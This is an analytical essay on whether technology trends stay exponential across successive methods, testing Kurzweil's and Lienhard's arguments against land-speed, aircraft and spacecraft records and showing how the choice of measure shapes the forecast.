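# Exponential Technology Trends and the Choice of What to Measure

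## The argument that the right measure keeps growing exponentially

Many measures of technology have grown by a roughly steady percentage a year for decades, and forecasters often extend these trends into the future. The choice of what to measure can reverse the forecast. Computer chips are the best-known case. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, first plotted the trend in 1965. Chipmakers kept to it mainly by shrinking transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits. A transistor can't be smaller than a few atoms, so anyone who tracks transistor size has to expect the trend to end.

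In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the American inventor and futurist Kurzweil (2001) accepted that Moore's law would end, writing that it would "die a dignified death no later than the year 2019". But he expected other ways of building computers to continue the exponential growth of computing. He had plotted the computing speed that $1,000 buys for 49 machines from across the twentieth century, and the growth began long before anyone had made a transistor. Kurzweil made the same claim about this measure in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

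The general form of the argument is that any single technology levels off, but the right quantity keeps growing exponentially as one technology replaces another. If so, we can infer little about the limits of future machines from the physical limits of current ones.

### Exponentials, logarithmic scales and S-curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in each equal period. Savings that earn 7% a year double about every ten years, whatever the balance. The time a quantity takes to double is its doubling time.

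Such growth is hard to read on an ordinary graph. Kurzweil told the radio programme Science Friday that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and buys 135 billion on the newest machine in his chart. That is an increase of about 19 quadrillion times, or 54 doublings (he said 75 quadrillion, but his two figures don't support that). The chart in his 2024 book ends in 2023, so the doubling time is about 19 months. On an ordinary axis tall enough for the newest machine, everything more than ten years older would lie within about one per cent of the bottom. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, which is steeper when the doubling time is shorter.

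The same compression hides errors. Kurzweil's chart spans about eighteen powers of ten, so a machine with half the value shown by the trend line sits below it by less than two per cent of the chart's height and appears to be on the line.

An S-curve is the path of a quantity that grows slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling. Rabbits in a new habitat follow one: they multiply until food and space run short. The commonest mathematical version is the logistic curve,

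P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, m the midpoint (the date at which P reaches half the ceiling) and r the steepness. Far below the ceiling a logistic curve is almost exactly exponential, and so early data can fit an S-curve and an endless exponential equally well.

Kurzweil calls each basic method of performing a function a paradigm. Vacuum tubes and integrated circuits, for example, are two paradigms of computing. To see what happens across paradigms, forecasters use an envelope curve, which traces the best performance available at each date, regardless of method. In *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for NATO's aerospace advisory group, Hetman described constructing one by plotting an S-curve for each system that performs a given function, then drawing the line that touches all the curves. He noted that this line is straight on a logarithmic scale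 in many of the published examples.

Particle accelerators are an example from outside computing. Their energies had risen exponentially since John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton built theirs in 1932. But Sessler (1988) pointed out in *New Particle Acceleration Techniques* that the envelope across all techniques was exponential, "not any particular technique". Each type of accelerator gained energy quickly and then levelled off, and a new type took over.

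### The four premises

Kurzweil does not set his case out as a formal proof, but it needs four premises.

1. Each method follows an S-curve.
2. When one measures the function itself, or the amount of it that a fixed sum buys, successive methods fall on a single exponential.
3. This alignment is a fact about technology and not an artefact of how somebody chose the variable.
4. The process that produced the earlier methods will supply the next one in time.

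It follows that a forecaster may extend the exponential past the limits of today's method.

**Single methods level off.** *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004) uses the vacuum tube as its example. In the 1950s engineers got more computing for the money by shrinking the tubes, until the tubes could get no smaller and still hold a vacuum.

Some researchers doubt that S-curves are the normal pattern. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), a study that uses patents to estimate rates of improvement, reviews earlier work and concludes that individual technologies improve exponentially over the long term. On this view, short stretches of noisy data can resemble S-curves, but the resemblance disappears with more years of data. Part of the disagreement is about where one technology ends and the next begins. The 2020 study cites Moore's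 law as the most famous long-run exponential, while Kurzweil classes it as an S-curve. The disagreement matters little, because if single technologies never levelled off, extrapolation would be even easier and nobody would need a broader measure.

**The methods line up when measured by function.** Kurzweil rejected both the size of transistors and the number on a chip as measures of progress. He wrote in 2001 that "the most appropriate measure to track is computational speed per unit cost", because it takes in "many levels of 'cleverness'". He meant design improvements such as pipelining, in which a processor starts on one instruction before it has finished the last, and caching, which keeps data close at hand for the next step. These make a computer faster for the same money without making its transistors smaller, so speed per dollar reflects them and a transistor count does not. Speed per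 dollar can also be calculated for a relay calculator, which has no transistors. Only a functional measure, one of what a machine does for its user, can put the calculator and the chip on one graph.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly reached a similar view in 2009, in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*. When he collected cases of exponential progress, he kept ratios, such as illumination per dollar, and left out totals, such as kilometres travelled or bits sent, because a growing population raises totals even when nothing improves. He argued that the long-run trend appears at a "higher emergent level" than any specific technology. He also found that most technical progress, including in the hardness of steel and the fuel economy of car engines, is not exponential on any measure he tried.

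However, a broad measure such as speed per dollar rises when engineers invent a better circuit, but also when factories get bigger or labour gets cheaper. A straight line on such a measure is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for the claim that new methods arrive on time.

The range of functions the claim covers also varies. The 2001 essay applies it to "all of technology". In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published by Edge, Kurzweil was more careful. He limited exponential growth to the processing and movement of information, and conceded that transport was at the top of an S-curve. He argued that telephones and networks now met many of the needs that people used to meet by travelling. That may well be true, but it replaces one function (moving people) with another (bringing them together) just when the first had stopped improving.

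The machines on Kurzweil's graph do line up along a trend. Lanier had asked whether Kurzweil was picking points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil replied that the trend became clearer as he added more machines, and he asked whether Lanier really imagined that some calculator from about 1901 could beat the price-performance of a machine from 2001. (Price-performance is the amount of a function that a fixed sum of inflation-adjusted money buys.) This is a good answer to the charge that he left out inconvenient machines, but adding more machines to the same graph can't settle whether he picked the axis after seeing which one gave a line.

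According to Kelly's essay, Moore was tracking several measures in the early 1960s, including the number of transistors made, the cost of each, the number of pins and the speed of the logic, and one series, components per chip, formed a neat curve. Kelly adds that engineers change metrics as technologies mature, and that Moore's law, "redefined", will never end. If people redefine the law after seeing the results, they are choosing the measure in hindsight, and a law that they may redefine whenever it fails cannot be used to forecast anything.

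**The next method will arrive in time.** The first three premises concern the past, so a forecast also requires a reason to expect the pattern to continue. Kurzweil argued that progress feeds on itself, because engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, and each advance speeds up the next. He also argued that as a method nears its ceiling, more money goes into research on its successors, one of which is usually already in use in some niche. By about 1960, when vacuum tubes could shrink no further, transistors had a strong market in portable radios. In 2001 he named three-dimensional chips, nanotubes, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing as technologies that could continue the trend after Moore's law. His argument requires only that one of them be good enough soon enough.

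That is a lot to assume. Sessler drew a much more modest conclusion from an envelope of the same shape, which was that physicists would need to develop new techniques to stay anywhere near the curve. He did not treat the curve as a guarantee that they would succeed. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) warns that extrapolation becomes less reliable when the forces behind a trend change. Research funding is one such force, and it can run out.

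The envelope may also level off eventually, and its continued rise is not enough to predict when. Kelly wrote of a long-run trend that "continues indefinitely", but Hetman expected the envelope itself to become a logistic curve in the long term. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy can support only a limited amount of computation, but he doesn't expect that limit to be reached this century.

### A worked example

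The example below shows how much regularity the argument needs. Suppose three methods perform the same function, with ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000 and midpoints in years 0, 20 and 40. Each follows the logistic formula above with r = 0.3, so it starts out growing at about 35% a year. The envelope is the performance of the best method at each date.

At the midpoints, the envelope is at 5, 50 and 500. It grows tenfold every 20 years, or 12% a year, and doubles about every 6 years. No single method produced this growth, and the first had levelled off by about year 15.

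The growth is very uneven over short periods. In year 12 the first method is nearly at its ceiling, and the envelope is growing by less than 1% a year. Around the end of that year the second method overtakes the first, and growth jumps to about 31% a year. Anyone who judged progress in year 12 by the best product on sale would have concluded that it had stalled.

Two variants each change one thing. In the first, the third method comes 20 years late, with its midpoint in year 60. In the second, it comes on time but its ceiling is 300, which is three times the previous method's ceiling instead of ten times.

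| Year | Third method on schedule | Third method 20 years late | Third ceiling only 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 40 | 500 | 100 | 150 |
| 50 | 953 | 100 | 286 |
| 60 | 998 | 500 | 299 |

The late arrival and the low ceiling each roughly halve the growth rate between the second midpoint and the third. With the late arrival, the envelope stays almost flat from year 30 to about year 53, growth between the midpoints falls to 5.9% a year, and the doubling time rises from 6 years to 12. With the low ceiling, there is no long pause, but growth falls to 5.6% a year and the doubling time rises to nearly 13 years. A forecaster who had extended the 12% line to year 40 would have predicted 500, which is five times the actual value with the late arrival and more than three times the actual value with the low ceiling. Even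 with neither change, the envelope goes flat after year 50 because the example has no fourth method.

So S-curves usually stack into an exponential only when new methods come at regular intervals and each raises the ceiling by a constant factor. Two irregularities could cancel out by luck. For example, a third method that came 20 years late with a ceiling of 10,000 would return the envelope to the old line in year 60, after a long flat stretch. If the intervals shrink, the line bends upward. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critical history of such predictions, describes Kurzweil's succession as a cascade in which each S-curve is steeper than the one before. For computing, Kurzweil claims a double exponential, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially.

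The envelope up to year 30 is the same in all three columns, so even a forecaster who fitted it carefully could not tell which future was coming. The third method's own performance is more informative, even while the method is still in its niche. In year 30 it performs at 47 if it is on schedule and at 0.1 if it is 20 years late. This supports Kurzweil's habit of looking for the successor in places like portable radios. A low ceiling is much harder to spot than a delay, because up to year 30 a method with a ceiling of 300 and a midpoint in year 40 performs almost the same as one with a ceiling of 1,000 and a midpoint in year 44.

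*Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, a paper on the acceleration of technical and social change, gives reasons to expect inventions to be very irregular. Innovations can arrive before earlier ones are exhausted, and they differ in size and in how fast they spread. The paper still predicts a fast-rising overall trend, with almost random fluctuations around it. Both can be true if there are many innovations and most are small, because early and late arrivals then average out, as do large and small jumps. A few large steps would average out much less, and Kurzweil counts only five paradigms in the history of computing up to 2001. His case is stronger if each of those paradigms contains many smaller, overlapping innovations.

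Even spacing is not always sufficient either. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) contains a theorem about a slightly different model, which multiplies S-curves together instead of taking the best one. Multiplication suits a system whose parts improve side by side, as when a faster chip and a better program each double a computer's speed. With evenly spaced midpoints, the product grows exponentially at first, but its growth rate falls as each component levels off, and it stops growing after the last midpoint. To maintain the original rate, engineers would have to add new components as fast as the old ones leveled off.

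## The speed of land vehicles

Land speed is a good first test of the argument because several methods of propulsion have succeeded one another over two centuries, and speed can be compared across all of them. In *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, Lienhard (1979) examined whether technology as a whole had begun to improve faster, using land transport as one of fourteen examples. He plotted steam carriages, locomotives, wheel-driven cars and jet cars on one graph and found that their speeds lay close to a single exponential. His land speed data end in 1965, leaving six decades in which to check the trend.

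### Lienhard's formula and his rules

Lienhard reasoned that engineers and the public come to expect a certain percentage improvement in a device within one working life, which he took to be 30 years. If a quality Q grows by a factor n in each such period, then

Q(t) = Q₀ × n^((t − t₀)/30)

where Q₀ is its value in a starting year t₀. The reasoning supplies the shape of the curve and the data supply n, which came to 1.86 for land transport. The thirtieth root of 1.86 is about 1.021, so speed grew by about 2.1% a year and doubled about every 33 years. Lienhard himself mostly quoted the time constant, 30/ln n, which is the time a quantity takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72). For land transport it is about 48 years.

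| Year | Vehicle | Speed (mph) | Fitted line (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1784 | Murdoch's steam carriage | 6–8 | 13 |
| 1829 | The Rocket, steam locomotive | 29 | 32 |
| 1893 | Empire State Express, steam locomotive | 112.5 | 120 |
| 1935 | Malcolm Campbell's wheel-driven car | 301 | 285 |
| 1965 | Craig Breedlove's jet car | 614 | 530 |

The last column is a least-squares fit to the logarithms of all the land speeds that Lienhard lists from 1803 on, and it reproduces his factor of 1.86. From 1803 to 1965, none of his vehicles falls more than about a fifth below the line. Kurzweil's argument depends on this pattern, in which the growth rate of the envelope stayed constant even as the methods changed.

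The trend looks smooth largely because it combines rail and road vehicles. A steam carriage reached about 33 mph in 1831, and the first official car record, in 1898, was only 39 mph, so the best road speed hardly rose in 67 years. Locomotives account for nearly all the growth in the combined trend over that period. The table also includes only dates when vehicles did well, so it misses slow periods. In 1922 the fastest car in the world was just 6 mph faster than a steam car of 1906 and nearly 40% below the trend line, but by 1935 Campbell's car was above the line.

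Lienhard required more of a measure than a straight line. First, engineers must really have been trying to improve the quality being measured. Speed qualified because people have always wanted to travel faster, but he left out the height of buildings, the span of bridges and the size of ships. Second, only human ingenuity and the supporting technology of the day could limit progress. That ruled out the depth record for divers wearing only breathing gear, because the human body limits how deep they can go.

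Two more rules determined where a series ended. A technology was "replaced" when a new development changed the character of the device, as electrical timekeeping did to the mechanical clock. Lienhard treated flight as a replacement for land transport and gave it a separate curve. A technology was "complete" when further inventions could no longer keep improving it. For example, the efficiency of steam power plants grew 2.5-fold every 30 years until about 1850, then flattened because of the limits of materials and thermodynamics.

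These are sensible rules, and Lienhard noted that some of the series he rejected would have helped his case. But applying them takes judgement. He ended the series for clocks when they gained electrical parts, but kept jet-powered cars in the series for cars. The rule about motivation is also awkward here. Lienhard included speed because people want to get from one place to another quickly, yet Breedlove's car carried one man in a straight line across a salt flat. Lienhard remarked that aircraft had become so fast that starting, stopping and turning now determined how long a journey took, but he did not apply this point to jet cars, where it was also true.

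His main finding was that an established technology keeps its rate of improvement, while newer technologies improve faster than older ones did. Mechanical clocks, steam power and land transport, which all began before the 1830s, had time constants of 33 to 49 years. Among technologies that began later, one that started about 36 years after another had a time constant shorter by a factor of e. The time constant was 13 years for air transport and 1.1 years for computers.

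Lienhard concluded that technology had fed upon itself since the 1830s, a view similar to Kurzweil's, but he saw acceleration only from one technology to the next. The speed of land vehicles kept growing at 2.1% a year as research laboratories and professional engineers arrived. Kurzweil, by contrast, claims that the growth rate of computing has been rising.

The acceleration is also the least well-supported part of the paper. Lienhard's formula implies that a device invented in 1979 should improve about five-million-fold every decade, which is absurd as a general rule. The newest technologies in his sample were computers and integrated circuits, which people had collected data on partly because they were improving so quickly.

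### The trend after 1965

Extending Lienhard's rate from Breedlove's 614 mph gives about 1,190 mph in 1997 and about 2,170 mph in 2026. The actual record in 1997 was 763.035 mph, a speed the extrapolated trend reaches in about 1976. The British fighter pilot Andy Green set the record on 15 October 1997 in Nevada's Black Rock Desert, driving Thrust SSC, a ten-ton car with two jet engines. Scientific American put the speed of sound during his runs at about 750 mph, so he broke the sound barrier on land.

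According to ABC News' *Driver who broke the sound barrier attempts another land speed record* (2026), Green's speed was still the outright record in August 2026. It is now about 35% of the speed the trend implies.

Starting from 614 mph is somewhat unfair to Lienhard, because that speed was above the fitted line. Breedlove's official record, which averages two runs in opposite directions, was also slightly lower, at 600.6 mph. The fitted line gives about 1,025 mph for 1997 and 1,865 mph for 2026. Thrust SSC was 26% below the line in its record year. That gap was smaller than the one in 1922, which later cars closed, so the 1997 result alone would not have refuted the trend. The gap is now 59%, and closing it would take a car almost two and a half times as fast as Thrust SSC.

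A forecaster in 1979 had little warning of this. The record was still the 622 mph that the rocket car Blue Flame had set in 1970, only about 12% below the fitted line. Lienhard thought that capsules driven through vacuum tubes by linear motors might keep the curve rising. In a later radio talk, the University of Houston's *Double in a Lifetime*, he said that cars on the Utah salt flats were "still increasing speed at that rate", but the record had risen only from 601 to 633 mph between 1965 and 1983, or about 0.3% a year, and the car that reached 633 mph had done so in Nevada.

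New methods kept arriving. Blue Flame introduced rocket propulsion only five years after Breedlove's run, but it raised the record by less than 4%, and a jet car took the record back in 1983. This resembles the case in the worked example where the next method arrives on time but has a low ceiling.

Physics explains part of the slowdown. Air resistance grows roughly with the square of speed, and the power needed to overcome it grows with the cube. A car of the same size and shape as Thrust SSC would need about 23 times the power to reach 2,170 mph. The wheels are also a problem. Lienhard noted in a talk about Thrust SSC that its wheels turned at 8,500 revolutions a minute. At that rate the metal at the rim accelerates at about 31,000 times gravity, and for a wheel of the same size this acceleration also grows with the square of speed. Green said in Air & Space's *800 MPH in a Jet-Powered Car*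 that no jet aircraft had shown it could sustain more than 1,000 mph at low level. In the extrapolation from Breedlove's run, cars pass that speed in about 1989.

Lienhard did not say in 1979 that land speed was nearly "complete" in his sense, though one could say that it was by 1965 and that his rule therefore did not predict further growth. Thermodynamics sets a maximum efficiency for steam engines that anyone can calculate without looking at the trend, but record cars have no agreed maximum speed. If forecasters call a technology complete only once its curve has flattened, they cannot use the rule to predict the flattening.

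Money explains part of it too. Members of the Thrust SSC team went on to work on Bloodhound, a car designed to exceed 800 mph. Smithsonian Magazine reported that its owner, Ian Warhurst, had spent as much of his own money as he could and wanted somebody else to take over. The project's next chief executive, Stuart Edmondson, said in *Bloodhound LSR project still alive* that the car was ready for an attempt if a wealthy investor came forward. The car has not taken the record. Even 800 mph would be little more than a third of the extrapolated figure for 2026, so more funding would not have put the record back on the trend.

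In August 2026 Green drove JCB Hydromax, which has two hydrogen-burning piston engines, at an average of 406.320 mph. Motorsport UK's *Hydrogen-Powered Streamliner Establishes New FIA World Land Speed Record at 406.320 MPH* (2026) announced this as a new world record, which it is for hydrogen cars, but it is only 3 mph faster than Donald Campbell's outright record from 1964. Engineers can keep setting records for a long time by adding categories, so someone who counted records instead of measuring speeds would see no slowdown.

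### What changes with the definition

The official definition of the land speed record changed when jet cars arrived. Until 1964 the international body for car racing required a car's engine to drive its wheels. Breedlove's first jet car, which reached 407 mph in 1963, had only three wheels and its engine drove none of them, so the body did not recognise its speed. In December 1964, after several jet cars had gone faster, the governing bodies for cars and motorcycles agreed to accept any vehicle that ran on wheels, whatever propelled it.

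Under the old definition, the record follows an S-curve. It rose from 39 mph in 1898 to 394 mph in 1947, or 4.8% a year, but then grew only about 0.2% a year, with the fastest wheel-driven car reaching 463 mph by 2018. Under the new definition, the record had reached 601 mph by the end of 1965 and still seemed to be growing exponentially. The officials had good reasons for the change, since three rival records had caused confusion. But the definition widened just as growth under the old one stalled, which matters when the full series is cited as evidence that new methods sustain a trend.

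Counting jet cars makes almost no difference to Lienhard's growth rate. If Donald Campbell's wheel-driven 403 mph replaces Breedlove's 614 mph as the last point, the growth factor per 30 years drops only from 1.86 to about 1.79, because the fit spans 160 years. The starting date matters far more. The official car record grew by 4.2% a year from 1898 to 1965, twice Lienhard's rate, and extending that trend would have given about 2,200 mph in 1997.

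AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* treats the same history as a set of straight lines on an ordinary scale. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, was looking for sudden jumps in past technologies. It measured the jump in each new record as the number of years that gain would have taken at the previous rate. Against one straight line through all the car records, no jump exceeded ten years. When the researchers divided the history into several lines, they found four larger jumps, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. Two early jet cars produced the first two, and the two records that Thrust SSC set in 1997 produced the last two.

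The change in the speed record's growth rate was much more dramatic than any single jump in the record. AI Impacts found that the record was rising by 1.8 mph a year just before the second jet car ran in 1964, and then by 164 mph a year through 1965. The first jet car, in 1963, did not break the old trend.

This is compatible with steady exponential growth over the longer period. The record stood still for most of the period from 1947 to 1964 and then shot up, but from 1947 to the end of 1965 it grew by an average of 2.3% a year, close to Lienhard's rate. The burst mattered for forecasting the record in 1966 but not for forecasting it over the century. Neither kind of trend line was useful for forecasting after 1997. Even the much gentler linear trend, an average rise of 7.3 mph a year between 1898 and 1997, would put the record near 975 mph today.

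Speed records are the best that anyone has achieved, and the speed of ordinary travel can follow a quite different trend. *Development of Operational Speed for Major Transport Modes, 1750-2020* defines operational speed as one that vehicles can maintain across a network. An average car can do 120 to 130 km/h, for instance, but few highway systems allow more than 110. By this measure, many kinds of transport speed up quickly after their introduction and then level off until a new technology arrives or the old one disappears. Once speed levels off, operators concentrate on efficiency, especially in energy use.

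Lienhard took a similar view of cars, saying in his talk on Thrust SSC that their speed reached maturity in the late 1930s. In the University of Houston's *Speed*, he noted that a Stanley steam car reached 150 mph in 1907 and that the winner of the 1999 Indianapolis 500 averaged 153 mph. This exaggerates the stagnation, because it compares a short sprint with an average over 500 miles, but the reasons he gave for limited speeds apply to any road. The energy of a crash rises with the square of speed, and a driver at the speed of sound would cover a long city block before reacting to danger. He doubted that his listeners' grandchildren would ever see ground travel above 200 mph.

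Trains soon proved him wrong. *What Price Speed*, an article in Ingenia by four railway engineers at Imperial College London, compared modern vehicles with those in a study from 1950. It reported that over those 55 years, high-speed passenger trains had raised speeds from 100 km/h to between 300 and 350 km/h (217 mph). That is growth of 2.0 to 2.3% a year, almost exactly Lienhard's rate, while the land speed record was falling behind it.

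The match means little because the starting figure is for an ordinary long-distance steam train and the final one is for the fastest services in the world. The Empire State Express had already reached 181 km/h in 1893, and growth from that speed is only about half a per cent a year.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest land vehicle, road or rail | 1803–1965 | 2.1% |
| Official car record | 1898–1965 | 4.2% |
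| Official car record | 1965–1997 | 0.75% |
| Official car record | 1997–2026 | 0 |
| Wheel-driven car record | 1898–1947 | 4.8% |
| Wheel-driven car record | 1947–2018 | 0.2% |
| Passenger trains, ordinary in 1950 to fastest in 2005 | 1950–2005 | 2.0–2.3% |

Every row measures speed on land, which is a functional measure, so a forecaster in 1965 could have followed the advice to track function instead of components and still not known which row to extend. Another option is to replace speed with the measure the Imperial College engineers used to compare vehicles, the power a vehicle uses per unit of weight and speed. By that measure, the best vehicles on land, at sea and in the air had all improved on the best of 1950. It may be a better guide to progress in transport, but anyone who switched to it only after the speed record stalled would be choosing the measure in hindsight.

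Critics have also used transport as evidence against Kurzweil, citing ordinary journeys more than record cars. In *Singularity draft review*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), observed that the average American spent more time in the car than a generation earlier and in many cases travelled more slowly. He argued that progress outside computing and communications had become very slow, and that believers in accelerating change ignored or dismissed this.

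Kurzweil's explanation on Edge, that communication had reduced the pressure on transport, fits badly with the Imperial College engineers' account. They reported that demand for travel was growing about tenfold each generation, while the time people spent travelling stayed at roughly an hour a day. People covered the extra distance in the same time mainly by switching to faster kinds of transport.

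## The speed of any vehicle

Cars fell far behind Lienhard's trend, but on Kurzweil's argument a car is only one method of carrying a person quickly, which suggests measuring the fastest vehicle of any kind. Aircraft overtook ground transport after the First World War, and spacecraft overtook aircraft in 1961, so this measure rose much further than the land speed record, but it stopped rising in 1969.

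### Curves through every means of transport

According to the National Academies, technology forecasting became a discipline after the Second World War because the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces. Speed was easy to plot, and the rocket engineer and science fiction writer G. Harry Stine (1961) explained how in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*. He began with a walker at 4 mph and a runner at 10, added a horse at 30 mph and a ship at 40, and then followed trains from 10 mph in 1830 to 128 mph in 1905. Aeroplanes went from 30 mph in 1903 to twice the speed of sound in the early 1950s, when their speeds began to level off and ballistic rockets took over. The speed of each kind of vehicle levelled off, but the line through all of them kept getting steeper.

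Stine found that the line bent upward even on a logarithmic scale, so speed had been growing faster than exponentially. An exponential never reaches infinity, but some faster-growing curves do so on a definite date. The simplest is

Q(t) = C / (T − t)

where C is a constant and T is the date at which the curve goes vertical. Q doubles whenever the time left before T halves, so successive doublings might take 40 years, then 20, then 10. Stine's curve went vertical in 1982, and he concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds" by then. He admitted that he had no idea how. By the same method, he expected one person to control as much energy as the whole Sun produces by 1981.

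His short-range forecasts were much better. He expected people to reach orbital speed in 1961, and Yuri Gagarin did so that April. He expected them to reach escape velocity, the speed of about 25,000 mph needed to leave Earth for good, soon afterwards, and Apollo 8 came very close to it in 1968.

Professional forecasters drew similar charts. Robert Ayres promoted envelope curves in the 1960s, and Joseph Martino, who worked on forecasting for the US Air Force, taught them in a 1972 textbook. The speed chart in Hetman's NATO survey runs from trains, cars and aircraft through missiles and chemical rockets to nuclear rockets, then interplanetary and interstellar spacecraft. Its time axis ends in 2000. When the survey appeared in 1977, the top speed of crewed vehicles had not risen for eight years and no nuclear rocket had flown. Hetman complained that authors had been repeating the same examples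 of envelope curves for a decade, and doubted that the method was making progress.

### The Air Force curve of 1953

The most famous success of such a curve supposedly came before Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In his essay on Moore's law for The Technium, Kelly wrote that the Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the speeds of the fastest air vehicles in 1953, because generals had to decide which planes to fund decades ahead. He took the result from *The Spike*, by the Australian writer Damien Broderick, in which the officers learn that they could have machines at orbital speed within four years and "could not believe their eyes". The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on that schedule, in October 1957.

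The story can be traced back to Stine's essay. Sullivan (1996) recommended the essay in the mailing-list post *PREDICTION* and dated it to May 1961. Broderick (1996) replied that he was citing some of Stine's "absurd hyper-predictions" in *The Spike*, so he probably got the Air Force story from Stine too. Stine was in a position to know, since he worked closely with William O. Davis, a former head of the Air Force office. But he was writing more than three years after Sputnik, and neither he nor Kelly reproduced the 1953 chart or cited a document from that year. The graph beside Kelly's account is labeled "Martino72", which suggests it came from Martino's textbook.

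The two versions also differ about the motive. In Broderick's, the curve astonished the officers, while in Stine's, they drew it to convince other people that space flight was coming and that the Air Force should act. If Stine's version is right, the wish to persuade may have affected how steeply they drew the curve.

To predict orbital speed by 1957, the Air Force forecasters would have had to bend this trend sharply upward. The fastest crewed flight of 1953 reached 1,612 mph, and a low orbit requires about 17,500 mph, nearly 11 times as much. At the 8% a year that Lienhard later found for aircraft, the record would have reached orbital speed in about 1984. Aircraft speeds had been growing faster since 1944, by about 12% a year, but even at that rate the record would have taken until the mid-1970s. An uncrewed rocket had already reached about 5,150 mph in 1949, but speed still had to grow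 from there by about 16% a year, twice Lienhard's rate, to reach orbit in 1957. The Air Force forecast therefore probably needed an accelerating curve like Stine's, which also reached infinite speed in 1982.

Kelly was wrong to write that a curve on a piece of paper was the "only voice" telling the Air Force that it could reach space. In 1948 a committee of scientists advising the US Defense Department had judged a satellite technically feasible, but found that nobody had shown a use that would justify the cost. *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a history of American space planning, describes how the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun persuaded a journalist at Collier's magazine that crewed space flight was imminent. The magazine ran a series on it across eight issues between 1952 and 1954.

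Most experts were still far too cautious, and a curve that gave 1957 would have been more accurate than their forecasts. Those forecasts improved quickly after Sputnik. The introduction to Stine's essay reports that at the start of 1958 Look magazine, drawing on pooled scientific opinion, put a Moon trip in the 1990s. In January 1960 the magazine's new timetable correctly put people in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969.

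The Air Force office probably drew a speed chart in 1953, but Stine is the only source for the claim that it pointed to 1957. His other curves show how badly the same method could fail.

### Records since 1965

Lienhard's data for air transport run from airships in 1884 to rocket planes in 1967, and speed grew 10.1-fold every 30 years. That is 8% a year, which means a doubling about every nine years. The Lockheed YF-12A, a crewed jet, flew at 2,070 mph in 1965. Extending the trend from that flight gives

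2,070 × 10.1^(61/30) ≈ 228,000 mph in 2026.

| Type of vehicle | Record holder | Year | Speed (mph) | Year the trend reaches that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed jet | SR-71 Blackbird | 1976 | 2,193 | 1966 |
| Crewed rocket plane | X-15 | 1967 | 4,520 | 1975 |
| Crewed spacecraft | Apollo 10 | 1969 | 24,791 | 1997 |
| Uncrewed probe | Parker Solar Probe | 2024 | about 430,000 | 2034 |

The jet record is now less than 1% of the extrapolated speed. A straight line on an ordinary scale would also have predicted too high a speed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* found that the record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1956. That year the Fairey Delta 2, a British research plane, raised it by as much as 19 years at the old rate would have, and it then rose by 129 mph a year until 1965. Even if it had risen by only 16 mph a year after 1965, the record would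 now be about 3,050 mph.

Lienhard left spacecraft out of his air speeds. Including them keeps the top speed at or above the trend for three more decades. Apollo 10 reached 24,791 mph as it returned from the Moon in May 1969, nearly nine times the trend value for that year, and the trend did not reach that speed until about 1997. The crew of Artemis II, who flew round the Moon in April 2026, came home at about the same speed, because any capsule falling back from the Moon arrives just below escape velocity, whichever rocket launched it. The top speed of human travel has hardly changed in 57 years and is now about a ninth of the extrapolated figure.

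Uncrewed probes are ahead of the trend. NASA's Parker Solar Probe reached about 430,000 mph in December 2024 during a close pass of the Sun, nearly twice the extrapolated speed for 2026. But the probe record has grown by an average of only 2.1% a year since 1976, when Helios 2, which also flew close to the Sun, reached about 157,000 mph.

Probe speeds are also hard to compare with those of other vehicles. Engineers measure them relative to the Sun, whose gravity supplies most of the speed on a close pass. Earth orbits the Sun at about 67,000 mph, so everyone on Earth is already travelling more than twice as fast as Apollo 10's record by that measure. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is still the fastest probe leaving the solar system, at about 38,000 mph. A forecaster can keep the trend exponential up to 2026 by including probes, but only by giving up the original function, which was to carry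 people.

At a conference on interstellar travel in the early 2010s, George Whitesides, then chief executive of the space tourism company Virgin Galactic, showed a plot of the top speed of human travel. His slide, which The Technium's *Plateau of Progress* reproduces, shows two centuries of steady growth followed by a plateau. Kelly puts the plateau at 14,000 mph, which is too low, since Gagarin went faster. Whitesides said that if tenfold increases resumed, people could reach the speed of light, about 670 million mph, by 2060.

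Going from Apollo 10's speed to light speed in about 50 years would take growth of 23% a year, nearly three times the 8% of Lienhard's trend. At 8%, people would get there in the 2140s. Kelly called the idea a "big if" and bet against light speed in this century. His bet is safe, because relativity rules out accelerating a vehicle to light speed. Physicists have known since 1905 that this limits any exponential growth in speed.

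### Physics, cost and demand

Nothing in physics stops a crew from going faster than 24,791 mph, but physics makes it extremely expensive. The speed a rocket can gain is

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀/m₁)

where vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ its mass with fuel and m₁ its mass without. The best chemical rockets have an exhaust speed of about 10,000 mph. Each extra 10,000 mph therefore multiplies the launch mass by e, or about 2.7. Reaching 228,000 mph this way would take about 8 billion tonnes at launch for every tonne that got there. For speed to grow exponentially with the same kind of engine, launch mass has to grow as the exponential of an exponential.

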